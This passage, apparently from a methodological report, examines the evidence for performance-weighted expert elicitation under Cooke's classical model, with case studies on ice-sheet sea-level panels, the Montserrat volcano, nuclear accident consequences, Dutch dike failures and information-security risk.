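In 42 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was above the median of its shuffled versions. In 20 studies it was in the top 5%, where chance would put only two or three. The worst experts stood out even more than the best, because shuffled panels reproduced the very low scores less often than the very high ones. Cooke and colleagues estimate that the random expert hypothesis might still hold in about one panel in five, and in such a panel the weights would not reflect real differences between experts.

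The test is strong evidence that experts differ in how well they answer seed questions, but it doesn't show that performance weighting is better than equal weighting. Cooke and colleagues argue that it does, because anyone who thinks equal weighting is at least as good must accept the random expert hypothesis, which the test rejects. But experts could differ in skill while ten questions measured the differences too poorly to improve on a plain average, and errors in opposite directions could cancel when everyone's answers are included. The test also can't separate lasting skill from anything else that affected a person throughout the session. For example, an expert who was tired all afternoon would look consistently bad. Correlated seed questions could have a similar effect.

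Hanea and colleagues used data from a geopolitical forecasting tournament to examine whether forecasting skill persists over time. Participants used the IDEA protocol to estimate the probabilities of events such as the release of a particular prisoner. From the third year on, the organizers put the previous year's best performers in a separate group without telling them. This group outperformed the others in each of those years, though its lead was not statistically significant in 2013–2014, the year Hanea and colleagues report in detail. Within the group, classical-model weights were slightly more accurate than equal weights, but this difference was also not significant, and the comparison was in-sample. The weights may have had little room to improve accuracy because the organizers had already selected the best forecasters.

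### Honest answers

Clemen also asked whether the weights give experts a reason to answer each question honestly. Cooke's proof that the weights reward honesty is about probabilities averaged over a long series of questions, which leaves room for gaming. Suppose an expert who knows nothing about the subject faces 20 seed questions. For nine of them, the expert gives an absurdly low 5% quantile and an absurdly high median, so the truth is sure to fall between the two. For another nine, the expert gives an absurdly low median and an absurdly high 95% quantile. Of the last two, the expert sets the whole range far too high for one and far too low for the other. The true answers then fall into the four bins exactly as often as they should, and the expert gets a perfect calibration score.

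An analyst would notice answers this crude but might miss a milder version. Cooke doesn't dispute the theoretical point, but replies that rewarding individual answers and finding a good combined distribution are different goals.

Cooke's example, like the coin tosses, shows that a score for single answers can hide bad calibration. Two weather forecasters each give a probability of rain for 1,000 days, using ten probabilities from 5% to 95% on 100 days each. For the first forecaster, it rains exactly as often as stated. For the second, it never rains when the stated probability is below 50% and always rains when it is above. A version of the Brier score in which higher is better gives the second forecaster 0.835 and the first 0.665, even though the second forecaster's probabilities are badly wrong.

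Whether this is a defect depends on what the forecasts are for. Anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella should prefer the second forecaster, who separates wet days from dry ones perfectly. An analyst who has to use the stated probabilities uncorrected in a risk calculation has more reason to prefer the first. Most classical-model studies are closer to the analyst's situation, so Cooke's choice is defensible, but it does not answer Clemen's objection.

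### When one person gets all the weight

Clients often object when one expert gets all the weight. Cooke and Goossens answer that the weighted experts already supply what a zero-weighted expert knows, and that zero-weighted experts are still useful as a reserve in case someone drops out. They also tell clients that there is no scientific objection to equal weights, as long as the equally weighted distribution is acceptably calibrated. Willy Aspinall, who has run many of these studies, prefers to give every expert some weight, and Cooke admits that this has worked well in practice.

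The held-out results somewhat support concentrating the weight on one expert. In studies where one expert received all the weight, the combined score was typically twice that of equal weighting, compared with 1.4 times in the other studies.

Performance weighting still has a problem if small changes to the seed questions would have selected different experts. A 2018 panel on ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights using every possible set of 13 questions, 560 in all. Eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to one depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues conclude that cross-validation supports the general method but not any particular set of weights. This matters to anyone using the results of a single study, because those results depend on that study's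 weights.

### Removing an expert or a seed question

Analysts therefore routinely remove seed questions and experts one at a time and recalculate. Cooke says that with ten seed questions, it is not unusual for the combined distribution's calibration score to change by a factor of two or three.

Removing a seed question can change the combined forecast substantially even when the calibration score stays fairly steady. In the real-estate study, removing any one of the 16 seed questions left the score between 0.29 and 0.54, compared with 0.33 originally. But in eight of the 16 cases, the combined distribution shifted by about as much as the experts differed from one another. Cooke and Goossens traced this to the calibration cut-off. The best combination would have been the first and third portfolio managers, but the second was better calibrated than the third, so no cut-off could include the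 third without the second. Removing certain questions lowered the second manager's calibration below the third's, which made the better combination possible. Removing the second manager from the panel had the same effect, even though that manager originally had no weight.

In a bachelor's thesis at Delft, *Robustness and Discrepancy Analysis in Expert Judgment Studies*, De Nooy (2025) removed experts and seed questions from 49 studies and recorded how much the calibration scores changed for five kinds of combination: equal weights, and global and item-specific weights, each with and without an optimized cut-off. Larger panels made all five more stable. More seed questions made some of them more stable, but the others showed no clear trend.

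Both kinds of item weights, and global weights with an optimized cut-off, were the most stable overall. Optimized weights often depend on one or two people, yet they were more stable than equal weights, possibly because most of the experts a researcher removes have no weight, so removing them often changes nothing. De Nooy measured stability by calibration scores, which can stay the same while the estimate changes, as in the real-estate study. An analyst should therefore also report how far the median and the range shift when the most heavily weighted expert is removed.

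### Near and distant questions

Cross-validation tests whether weights from some seed questions work on others. The held-out questions are in the same field and format as the rest, and their answers can be found out. For target questions like these, the evidence favors performance weighting. It usually gives narrower ranges than equal weighting, with little or no loss of calibration, and somewhat better single estimates. This benefit is an average over many panels, and in about one in seven, equal weighting did at least as well on the held-out questions.

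None of this measures how well the weights work as the target questions become less like the seed questions. In a Dutch study of dike failures, the seed questions were about how measured water levels compared with a model's predictions at about 2 meters above the baseline. The target questions were about the same comparison above 3.5 meters. It is reasonable to expect the same people to be good at both, but a test on held-out questions at 2 meters can't confirm it.

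Seed questions can also look relevant but fail as a test. For a study of space debris over the following ten years, the analysts asked how many tracked particles had entered orbit in each year from 1961 to 1986. The experts didn't know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth. The real numbers varied almost at random, so the test gave little information about how well the experts understood future debris. Cooke and Goossens count this as an unsuccessful choice of seeds.

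Cooke and colleagues accept that the cross-validation results might not extend to target questions if the differences between experts came from something specific to the seed questions. Resampling can't rule this out, because every resample comes from the same seeds. The gap between seed and target questions is widest for one-off events and for outcomes decades away, which include many of the questions people ask about AI. If analysts can't find seed questions that people accept as relevant, Cooke and Goossens advise them to give up the aim of rational consensus. Analysts can still survey the range of opinion in the field, or give each interested group an equal share of the panel.

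## Ice-sheet loss and sea-level rise: two weighted panels

The ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica hold enough water to raise the world's oceans by about 65 meters. The largest uncertainty in sea-level projections is how much of that water will reach the sea by 2100. Continent-wide measurements began only in 1992, and computer models still represent some of the most important processes poorly.

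Two panels have used the classical model to estimate the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise. *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise* (Bamber and Aspinall, 2013) reports on the first, which answered questionnaires in 2010 and 2012. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) reports on the second, which met in 2018. Its supplement gives the individual experts' scores.

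An ice sheet gains mass from snowfall and loses it when ice melts at the surface and when glaciers carry ice into the ocean. Scientists usually divide Antarctica's ice into two sheets. Large parts of the western sheet rest on ground below sea level, and floating shelves at its edge hold back the ice inland. If warm seawater destroys those shelves, the ice behind them may flow out much faster, and the loss may be irreversible. The eastern sheet is about ten times larger and probably less sensitive to warming, and extra snowfall could even make it grow.

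### The 2012 panel

Bamber and Aspinall invited 26 leading experts. Fourteen answered the first survey, and 13 of them answered the same questions again two years later. The experts gave quantiles for how fast each ice sheet would be raising sea level in 2100. They relied on their own expectations of climate change, and their pooled estimate of warming by 2100 was about 3.5 °C above pre-industrial temperatures.

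Only four seed questions determined the weights, and Bamber and Aspinall say that more would have been desirable. (*Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* lists ten experts and 11 seed questions for this panel. The higher number of seeds might come from questions with several parts.) It is hard to distinguish a good expert from an overconfident one with only four answers. An expert could still get a calibration score of 0.25 if two of the four true answers fell outside their 90% ranges, one above and one below.

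The experts had not estimated the total rise by 2100, so Bamber and Aspinall derived it. They fitted a lognormal curve, which has a long upper tail, to the three pooled quantiles for each ice sheet. Then they drew 10,000 values from each curve and summed them across the ice sheets. They assumed that Greenland and West Antarctica tend to lose ice together (a correlation of 0.7) and that East Antarctica tends slightly the other way (−0.2). This gave a median rate of 5.4 millimeters a year in 2100, with a 5% chance of 17.6 or more. They then assumed that the rate increased linearly from 0.9 millimeters a year at the start, which gave a median rise of 29 cm between 2010 and 2100 and a 95th percentile of 84 cm.

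The weights also made a large difference to the question of whether the recent ice loss was a long-term trend or natural variation. The average probability of a long-term trend was about 60% in both surveys with equal weights, but 34% in 2010 and 50% in 2012 with performance weights. Since the performance weights came from so few seed questions, it is hard to tell whether the lower figures reflect better judgment or just the opinions of one or two people.

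### The dispute over 84 centimeters

In 2015 Hylke de Vries and Roderik van de Wal objected that the 84 cm depended heavily on choices the experts had never made. Three quantiles don't determine a distribution, so the analyst has to choose a curve. A lognormal curve needs a lowest possible value, and nobody had asked the experts for one. When de Vries and van de Wal chose that value so that the curve passed exactly through all three quantiles, the median stayed at 29 cm but the 95th percentile rose to 117 cm. A different choice gave 70 cm. They concluded that a 95th percentile anywhere from about 70 to 120 cm was consistent with the experts' answers.

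They also objected that a weighted average hides disagreement. The experts differed widely about the upper limits for Antarctica, and the weighted values were far above what a typical expert had said. The critics therefore gave every expert equal weight and described the spread of their answers separately for each quantile. They drew a low, a middle and a high value from those spreads, built a distribution from the three values, and repeated this thousands of times. Their central estimate of the 95th percentile was 53 cm, with half of the results between 38 and 77 cm. The median rose slightly, to 35 cm.

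The critics had said that the weights took account of how expert and confident the participants considered themselves. In *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) replied that this was a misunderstanding. The questionnaire asked for such self-ratings, but the analysis didn't use them.

The reply's main argument is that the critics' method amounts to averaging the experts' quantiles, which often gives overconfident results. Cooke (2016), in *Cross Validation of Classical Model for Structured Expert Judgment*, reports that such averages had the best combined score in only four of 33 panels. The comparison isn't exact, because the critics also sampled the spread of the answers, while a plain average keeps only the center. But their 53 cm has a similar weakness, because it is a middle estimate of the 95th percentile. Someone who doesn't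 know which expert is right has to allow for the higher estimates too, and would usually get a higher 95th percentile.

The reply is weaker on the choice of curve. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke explain that their software fitted the lognormal curves without anyone separately choosing the lowest value, and they accept that other choices were possible. This explains where the 84 cm came from, but the figure still depends on the curve. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections*, a 2017 paper on Antarctica, reports that its projections also depended considerably on how the analysts interpreted the experts' answers, particularly in the tails.

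The critics also suspected that a few experts with very high estimates happened to have large weights. A later pilot with nine experts from the first panel suggests that weighting can lower estimates instead. In the supplement, Bamber and colleagues report the pilot's estimates of the ice sheets' contribution by 2100 with 3 °C of warming, calculated as if the ice sheets were independent. Equal weights gave a median of 58 cm and a 95th percentile of 112 cm. Performance weights, which left only two experts with any influence, gave 31 cm and 72 cm. The pilot used different questions, so its results don't settle how weighting affected the original 84 cm.

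### The 2018 panel

For the second, more ambitious study, thirteen experts met in Washington, DC, and nine near London, for two days each. The organizers chose people who had recently published on ice sheets. They tried to balance age, gender and specialism, and to avoid inviting several people from the same research group. They also invited nine others who couldn't or didn't want to come. The experts discussed the target questions together but answered them privately. On the second day they saw preliminary combined results and could revise their answers, though few did.

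The experts considered two scenarios, in which temperatures reach 2 °C or 5 °C above pre-industrial levels by 2100 and then stop rising. Fixing the temperature separated their views about ice from their views about emissions and climate. For each scenario and ice sheet, they gave quantiles for snowfall, melting and the flow of ice into the sea in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300.

The analysts excluded two experts, one who had used different definitions and one who had misread the baseline. The remaining 20 each answered 16 seed questions. Their calibration scores ranged from about one in 70 million to 0.52, while their information scores on the seed questions differed by less than a factor of three. The two best-calibrated experts were among the three least informative on the seed questions, so the weights favored people who had given wide ranges.

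Bamber and colleagues chose a cut-off of 0.01 so that both workshops would have some influence. An optimized cut-off would have given all the weight to the top two experts. Eight experts passed the 0.01 cut-off, six from the Washington workshop and two from the European one. The top two still had 58% of the weight, and the other six had between 3% and 11% each. The combined score on the seed questions was 0.48, only slightly lower than the 0.49 with the optimized cut-off.

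The lower cut-off probably also made the estimates more stable. Cooke and colleagues had found that this panel's weights changed drastically depending on which three seed questions they left out. With the lower cut-off, removing any one seed question left the combined distribution's calibration score between 0.29 and 0.66, compared with 0.63 with all of them included. Removing either of the top two experts shifted the estimates more than removing any other expert.

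One of the heavily weighted experts had also misunderstood a question. When ice that rests below sea level flows away, seawater fills part of the space, so only some of the lost ice raises sea level. Four of the 22 experts, including this one, had counted all of it. The analysts used an ice-sheet model to correct the heavily weighted expert's Antarctic answers. Such a misunderstanding matters much more when a few people have most of the influence than it would in an equally weighted panel of 20.

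The published results for 2100 include about 8 cm that the analysts added to the experts' answers to account for the rate of ice loss in 2000–2010. With 2 °C of warming, the ice sheets contribute a median of 26 cm, and the 95th percentile is 81 cm. With 5 °C, the figures are 51 and 178 cm. The total rise with 5 °C, which also includes the expansion of warmer seawater, mountain glaciers and changes in water stored on land, has a median of 111 cm and a 95th percentile of 238 cm. The chance that it exceeds 2 meters is between 5% and 17%, and a rise that large could displace up to 187 million people.

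The two workshops broadly agreed about the 5 °C scenario. Before the 8 cm adjustment, the weighted median was 44 cm for the Washington experts and 42 cm for the Europeans. They agreed less about 2 °C, where the medians were 19 and 11 cm.

Bamber and colleagues conclude that experts had become more uncertain since the first panel, as they learned more about how ice sheets could become unstable. That is plausible, but the two studies also differed in their questions, warming scenarios and treatment of the links between ice sheets, and these differences could explain part of the increase in uncertainty.

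Later model-based estimates have lower medians. *Projected land ice contributions to twenty-first-century sea level rise* gives a median of 25 cm by 2100 under current emissions pledges, about half of it from glaciers outside the ice sheets. The ice sheets' share is therefore roughly half the panel's median for 2 °C. Under pessimistic assumptions about Antarctica, the median for all land ice rises to 42 cm. The upper tail therefore remains a concern in the models too, though its probability depends on how credible those assumptions are.

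### What the weighting changed

The supplement allows two comparisons between equal and performance weights. The first treats the ice sheets as independent and compares all 20 experts, equally weighted, with the two who would have received all the weight under the optimized cut-off. The second includes the links between ice sheets and compares equal and performance weights for the eight experts who passed the lower cut-off. The figures below are in centimeters for 2100 with 5 °C of warming, without the 8 cm adjustment.

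| Experts and weights | Ice sheets | Mean | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20, equal weights | Independent | 86 | 81 | 177 |
| Top two, performance weights | Independent | 56 | 51 | 130 |
| Best eight, equal weights | Linked | 63 | 46 | 179 |
| Best eight, performance weights | Linked | 59 | 43 | 170 |

In the first comparison, performance weighting lowered the whole distribution. The 95th percentile fell the most in centimeters, by 47 cm (27%), but the median fell by a larger percentage (37%). The effect was smaller with 2 °C of warming, when the median fell from 31 to 24 cm and the 95th percentile from 78 to 64 cm.

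In the second comparison, the weights made little difference. They lowered the median by 3 cm and the 95th percentile by 9 cm. With 2 °C of warming, they raised the median by 1 cm and lowered the 95th percentile by 2 cm.

The medians and 95th percentiles can't be compared between the first two rows and the last two, because dependence between the ice sheets affects them. The means can be compared, because dependence doesn't affect the mean of a sum. Most of the reduction in the mean came from dropping 12 experts, which lowered it from 86 to 63 cm. Weighting the other eight unequally lowered it further to 59 cm.

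These figures also imply that the 12 excluded experts expected about 100 cm on average, far more than the eight who remained. Like expert B in the invented panel, they lost influence because their ranges fitted the seed answers badly, not because anyone had shown that their estimates were too high.

### Adding up three ice sheets

The total depends on whether the ice sheets are likely to lose a lot of ice at the same time. The first panel's analysts had assumed correlations, but the second panel's analysts asked the experts about them. For example, they asked experts how likely melting in Greenland was to exceed their median estimate if the flow of ice from Greenland exceeded their median for that. They also asked the same question about the 95th percentiles. If the two processes were unrelated, the answers would be 50% and 5%.

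The second kind of question is necessary because quantities that are only loosely related in normal conditions can reach extremes together. Two glaciers might usually respond to their own local weather, but a very large loss from one would suggest widespread warming that also affects the other. The most common statistical model of correlation, the Gaussian, can't represent this properly because it treats sufficiently extreme values as almost unrelated unless the correlation is perfect.

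The 36 possible pairs of processes were too many to ask the experts about, so the analysts selected ten and added three links between ice flows from different ice sheets. They then built a joint distribution for each expert, calculated that expert's total, and combined the totals using the weights.

For 2300 with 5 °C of warming, the estimated 95th percentiles are 332 cm for Greenland, 378 cm for West Antarctica and 498 cm for East Antarctica. If all three always reached their extremes together, the 95th percentile of the total would be the sum, 1,208 cm. If they were independent, all three would exceed their 95th percentiles only once in 8,000 cases, and the total's 95th percentile would be 823 cm. With the links the experts described, it is 966 cm. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* later used this panel to illustrate how analysts who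 ignore such links can underestimate the probability of extremes.

The experts judged these links only for 2100 with 5 °C of warming, but the analysts applied them to every other date and to the 2 °C scenario. The weights also came from questions about single quantities, and Hanea and Nane warn that people who are good at such questions may be worse at judging dependence. That warning matters here because the links added 143 cm to the 95th percentile for 2300.

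### How closely the seed questions matched 2100

The briefing for the second panel gives an example of a seed question from the first. It asked how much ice, in kilograms per square meter, Iceland's nine main glaciers and ice caps had gained or lost on average in 2009–2010. The question suits ice-sheet scientists because it involves snowfall and melting, which also matter in Greenland and Antarctica. It also tests whether they recognize how little they know about a quantity they haven't looked up.

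The question on Iceland's annual balance concerns a single year on small ice caps that scientists had already measured. The target questions are about how the much larger ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica will respond to decades of warming, and the worst outcomes depend on processes that nobody has measured on that scale. In the 5 °C scenario, Greenland supplies about half of the average contribution to sea-level rise by 2100, but in the highest tenth of outcomes Antarctica supplies 134 of the 194 cm. Bamber and colleagues attribute this to unstable ice that rests below sea level, and the Iceland question tests very little knowledge of how such ice behaves.

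The experts disagreed even about what was causing the current ice loss in West Antarctica. Seven of the 22 mainly blamed natural variability, seven gave more weight to outside causes such as warming, and eight considered the two equally important. The 2018 paper *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* cautions that calibrating experts against known data can be difficult when the phenomenon has never been observed and its causes are poorly understood.

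More seed questions of the same kind would help only in part. Sixteen is already more than most panels use, but a well-calibrated expert should, on average, have fewer than one of the 16 true answers fall above their 95% quantile. If an expert underestimated the upper tail, so that 10% of true answers fell above that quantile instead of 5%, there would still be a 19% chance that none of the 16 did. The test is therefore weakest for the upper tail, which matters most when building sea walls.

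The seed questions are better evidence about how wide the experts' ranges should be than about where those ranges should lie. Someone who was overconfident about Iceland may well be overconfident about Antarctica, which is a reasonable argument for giving that person less weight. It is a much weaker argument for lowering the average estimate for 2100 from 86 to 59 cm, because the seed questions don't test whether the excluded experts were wrong to expect more ice to collapse.

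## Volcanoes, nuclear accidents, floods and information security

Nobody will know until 2100 how accurate the ice-sheet panels were. Volcanologists on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, who began using the classical model in 1995, learned the answers to many of their target questions within a year or so. Experts' estimates of the effects of nuclear accidents, dike failures and cyber attacks are much harder to check.

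### Montserrat

In 1976 a volcano on the French island of Guadeloupe became restless. The authorities moved much of the population away for several months, the feared eruption never came, and the scientists quarreled in public. Willy Aspinall and Gordon Woo later proposed the classical model as a way to avoid a repeat. Soon afterward, in July 1995, the Soufrière Hills volcano on nearby Montserrat became active after 400 quiet years. The volcano covers a third of the island, which is only 80 square kilometers. According to *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment* (Aspinall, 2006), this was the first volcanic emergency in which scientists used a formal elicitation procedure.

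The organizers wrote the seed questions in a hurry during the first weeks. They wanted to test how people reasoned about volcanic hazards, not how much science they knew. One question was about the percentage of deaths worldwide caused by pyroclastic flows, fast avalanches of hot gas and ash that kill nearly everyone in their path. Another was about the cost of a well-known evacuation.

More than 70 scientists and technicians took the test. Cooke and Goossens list a Montserrat panel of 77 people with only five seed questions. An optimized cut-off would have given one person all the weight. That person's calibration score was 0.61, against 0.39 for equal weighting. On five questions, a score of 0.61 means one true answer fell outside the expert's 90% range and the other four split evenly around the median. A score of 0.39 means all five fell inside the range, but four were on the same side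 of the median. The difference is hardly meaningful, and with 77 people taking such a short test, somebody was likely to do well by luck.

Aspinall describes a way to make the weights less unequal. The analyst switches off the optimized cut-off and multiplies the test statistic T by a fraction, as if the experts had answered fewer seed questions. Without this reduction, the highest weight on Montserrat was 48,000 times the lowest. Halving T reduced the ratio to 174, and dividing T by three reduced the ratio to 27. Aspinall says that the people who commission a study find such weights easier to accept. The combined ranges also become wider, which he regards as a cautious picture of the group's uncertainty. But flattening the weights also reduces the effect of the experts' test performance on the result.

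The experts estimated probabilities for the branches of an event tree, such as whether the eruption would stop within six months, whether the growing lava dome would collapse, and whether pyroclastic flows would stay in the Tar River area or reach places to the north and west. Analysts then fed the probabilities into a simulation of casualties. The authorities received curves showing the chance of at least 1, 10 or 100 deaths over the next six months. They could compare these with the risks from hurricanes and earthquakes, and see how much a larger exclusion zone would reduce the risk.

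The public version of the event tree left out the uncertainty ranges because the team thought they would make it harder to understand. Aspinall also values the procedure because it protects individuals. People answered semi-confidentially, so they could state unpopular views on life-and-death questions. Local technicians also had a say that a traditional hierarchy would have denied them.

Many of the forecasts later resolved. In *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, 2013), Aspinall scores 110 of them with the Brier skill score. The ordinary Brier score, BS, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The skill score compares it with the score of a reference forecast, such as the event's long-run frequency:

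BSS = 1 − BS/BS(reference)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and any forecast that beats the reference scores above zero. The Montserrat forecasts scored above zero in 84 of the 110 cases (76%), including 61 of the 75 on which lives depended (81%). The 14 life-critical forecasts that did not beat the reference included some important life-threatening scenarios.

Counting positive scores is a generous test. If the reference forecast is 20% and the event doesn't happen, any forecast below 20% counts as a success. The forecasts were also all about one volcano, so a single long pause in the eruption could have settled several of them at once. Even so, almost no other classical-model study has as long a record on real target questions. The record is evidence for the procedure as a whole but not for the weights, because neither of Aspinall's accounts gives the equally weighted forecasts to compare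 with.

Aspinall reports both equal-weighted and performance-weighted results for a study of deaths in Kuwait from the oil fires after the 1991 Gulf War. The six experts' best estimates ran from 13 to 2,874 deaths. Equal weighting gave 82, with a 90% range of 18 to 400, while performance weighting gave 35, with a range of 16 to 54. Kuwait based a compensation claim on the lower figure, but a United Nations commission refused to admit this form of evidence because it was "not actual data". Nobody can count these deaths directly, so it is impossible to say whether the narrower range was justified.

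### Nuclear accidents

The joint European and American project of the 1990s split the consequences of a reactor accident into separate subjects and gave each its own panel. The experts estimated how a radioactive plume would spread, how quickly particles would settle on the ground in dry and wet weather, how radioactive material would move through soil and animals, what doses people would receive, and what early illnesses they would suffer. Reports listed in *SEJ applications* (2022), a list of classical-model studies, also cover late health effects and radiation from material on the ground. Cooke and Goossens give no scores for those two subjects, probably because there were no usable seed questions.

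For dry deposition, the seed questions were about settling speeds that researchers had already measured. The measured combinations of substance, particle size, wind speed and surface were close to those in the target questions but didn't match them exactly.

The experts could not assess some target quantities directly. The models of soil, plants and animals contain transfer coefficients, which set how fast material passes from one part of the environment to another. The institutes that had built and maintained these models could not find anyone able to quantify the uncertainty in the coefficients. The analysts instead asked about quantities that were measurable in principle, then worked backward to find distributions for the coefficients that would reproduce the answers.

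Cooke and Goossens explain that the project used equal weights because it aimed for political consensus, with equal numbers of experts from the interested groups. They also calculated performance weights, and the scores below compare the two weightings on the seed questions.

| Panel | Experts | Seed questions | Calibration, equal weights | Calibration, performance weights | Information, equal weights | Information, performance weights |
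|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the plume | 8 | 23 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 1.09 |
| Dry deposition | 8 | 14 | 0.001 | 0.52 | 1.18 | 1.34 |
| Wet deposition | 7 | 19 | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Movement through animals | 7 | 8 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 1.78 | 2.70 |
| Movement through soil | 4 | 31 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Internal doses | 8 | 55 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Early health effects | 9 | 15 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

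Performance weighting narrowed the uncertainty ranges in six of the seven panels. The information score rises by about 0.2 when every range shrinks by a fifth, on whichever scale (ordinary or logarithmic) the analysts used. By this rough conversion, the ranges were about a fifth narrower for the plume and for internal doses, and nearly two-thirds narrower for animals. They hardly changed for soil or early health effects. For wet deposition they became about a third wider, which was an improvement because the true values had fallen outside the equally weighted ranges far too often. These are in-sample results, and Cooke and Goossens don't report how the widths changed on the target questions.

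The calibration scores are the stronger argument for using performance weights here. In the dry-deposition panel, 13 of the 14 true answers were above the equally weighted median. Averaging can't remove an error that most of the panel shares, and performance weighting avoided it only by giving one expert all the weight. Cooke and Goossens accept equal weights only if the result is acceptably calibrated, and by the usual 5% standard, the equally weighted results of three of these panels were not. A project that had chosen equal weights for political reasons therefore had good reason to reconsider them for both kinds of deposition, though performance weights were no better for soil.

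### Dutch flood defenses

Dutch law sets a maximum yearly chance of failure for each dike, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 30,000. River records are too short to test such small probabilities, so engineers calculate them with physics-based models. Taken together, the official calculations imply a breach somewhere in the Netherlands every few years, but breaches are rarer than that. Rongen therefore asked 12 specialists about the dikes along the Dutch branches of the Rhine (*Evidence-Based Expert Judgment in Flood Risk*, 2024).

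One of the ten seed questions was about the highest flow in the coming December at Lobith, where the Rhine enters the Netherlands. Two others used damage from Typhoon Hagibis in Japan, because Dutch dikes rarely fail. The experts estimated how many of 29 overtopped dikes had failed (ten), and how many of 142 failures were due to piping (two), in which water seeping under a dike washes out the sand beneath it.

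Rongen used the experts' answers to estimate the chance of failure in two ways. The simpler way began by asking at what peak flow at least one dike in the whole river system would fail. An expert's quantiles for this flow amount to a curve showing the chance of failure at each flow, k. Combining the curve with the known frequency of peak flows, f(k), gives the yearly probability of failure:

P(failure) = ∫ f(k) × P(failure given k) dk

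For the existing dikes, the experts' answers implied yearly probabilities from 1 in 30 to 1 in 17,000 (Rongen also gives the lower end as 1 in 30,000). Most were below 1 in 100. The physics-based models gave 1 in 100 to 1 in 15, depending on how strongly failures at different dikes are linked. The experts thought the dikes were safer than the models implied.

Rongen considers these estimates plausible, and they fit the lack of recent breaches. But the experts already knew about that history. They had also discussed the 1995 high water, which reached roughly 12,000 cubic meters per second, and the flow of 16,000 for which engineers had designed recent river works. Most experts thought the first dike would fail between these two flows. They agreed partly because they used the same reference points, so their agreement isn't independent evidence that the models are wrong.

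The more detailed method produced much worse results. The experts estimated the water levels at which individual dikes would fail in particular ways, and Rongen used their answers to adjust the model results for 525 dike sections. For some experts, the adjusted results implied a failure more than once a year. The same expert's two estimates could differ by a factor of up to 100.

The wide ranges that the classical model often rewards caused this. An expert who is very unsure when a dike will fail leaves some chance of failure at ordinary water levels, which occur all the time. If each of 525 sections has an independent 1% chance of failing at a level that the river reaches every year, the chance that at least one fails in a given year is 99.5%. The 1% chance determines this result, although it would look negligible on a seed question because it lies well outside the expert's 90% range.

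The two best-calibrated experts, who together had 58% of the weight, gave wide ranges of this kind. For one dike, the model's estimate of the yearly chance of failure through piping was about 1 in 1,100, while their answers implied a chance 10 to 100 times higher. Yet the experts as a group had the impression that the piping model overstated the risk. Rongen concludes that the experts with the best scores lacked the technical knowledge to give accurate probabilities for every type of failure. Their scores rightly reflected their awareness that they were unsure, but good calibration couldn't make up for the missing knowledge.

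On the seed questions, performance weighting did only slightly better than equal weighting, with a calibration score of 0.64 against 0.57 and somewhat narrower ranges. Rongen plots the failure probabilities with both kinds of weights but doesn't state the combined figures. Performance weights lowered the estimated danger in the ice-sheet panel, but for piping they moved the combined estimate toward the two experts with the highest figures, so the method doesn't inherently lower risk estimates.

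Rongen had more success with extreme flows on the tributaries of the Meuse. Experts who hadn't seen the flow records estimated both fairly common floods, which could be checked against the records, and very rare ones. Rongen weighted the experts by their performance on the common floods, then combined their estimates with the measurements. This left much less uncertainty about rare floods than the measurements alone. The experts also judged how strongly high flows in different tributaries are related. All of them passed a test of this skill, although not all had passed the calibration test on the flows themselves. The seed and target questions in this study were about the same rivers and differed mainly in how rare the floods were, a much smaller gap than between Japanese typhoon damage and a particular Dutch dike.

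### Information security

*Quantifying information security risks using expert judgment elicitation* (Ryan, Mazzuchi and colleagues, 2012) is the nearest precedent for estimating the risk of cyber attacks that use AI, because it deals with attackers, who, unlike volcanoes and rivers, change their behavior to get around defenses.

The study used expert judgment because, after 30 years of research, nobody had collected enough reliable data to quantify an organization's security risk. A competent security manager could judge only whether the risk was high or low. Experiments, surveys and observations all had serious weaknesses. Two security specialists and two specialists in expert judgment wrote a questionnaire, tested it on a few security experts, and then used it in structured interviews. The paper's abstract describes the results as prior distributions for the parameters of cyber-attack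 models. Priors are starting estimates that analysts revise as data come in, so they are a sensible use of expert judgment in a field that changes quickly.

Cooke and Goossens list an information-security panel with 13 experts, ten seed questions and 22 other questions. It is almost certainly the panel in the 2012 paper, since Juliana Lopez de la Cruz, who co-wrote that paper, had written a Delft thesis on the subject in 2004. On the seed questions, performance weighting had a calibration score of 0.71, slightly below the 0.80 for equal weighting. Its information score was 1.72 against 1.01, which means its ranges were roughly half as wide. Cooke and Goossens don't report what either weighting implied about the attacks.

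All of the benefit therefore came from narrower ranges, which are also what an adaptive opponent undermines most. Seed questions about past attacks can show that an expert's ranges were wide enough for the methods attackers used at the time. If attackers then change their methods, ranges of that width may be too narrow, and halving the width makes this more likely. The delay before publication adds to the problem. The scores were already in print in 2007, five years before the paper appeared, so anyone using the published distributions was relying on judgments at least five years old.

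Few others have done the same. As of August 2022, *SEJ applications* had one entry under information security, compared with 31 under natural hazards. The list may be incomplete, and people other than Cooke's colleagues have also shown interest in the idea. *Indicators of expert judgement and their significance* (2014), a study of cyber-security experts, calls weighting people by their calibration a natural and state-of-the-art approach.

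### How often the experts had been proved right or wrong

The dry-deposition panel erred in the same direction on nearly every seed question, even though scientists who study deposition have the best opportunity to learn from their mistakes, because they can release particles, measure where they settle, and repeat the experiment. Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful knowledge either. In another study in the Delft database, nine experts tried to predict the next morning's opening price on the Amsterdam stock exchange. They had a new result to learn from every trading day, and their combined forecast had a calibration score of 0.95, but the experts could not predict the price better than a simple historical average.

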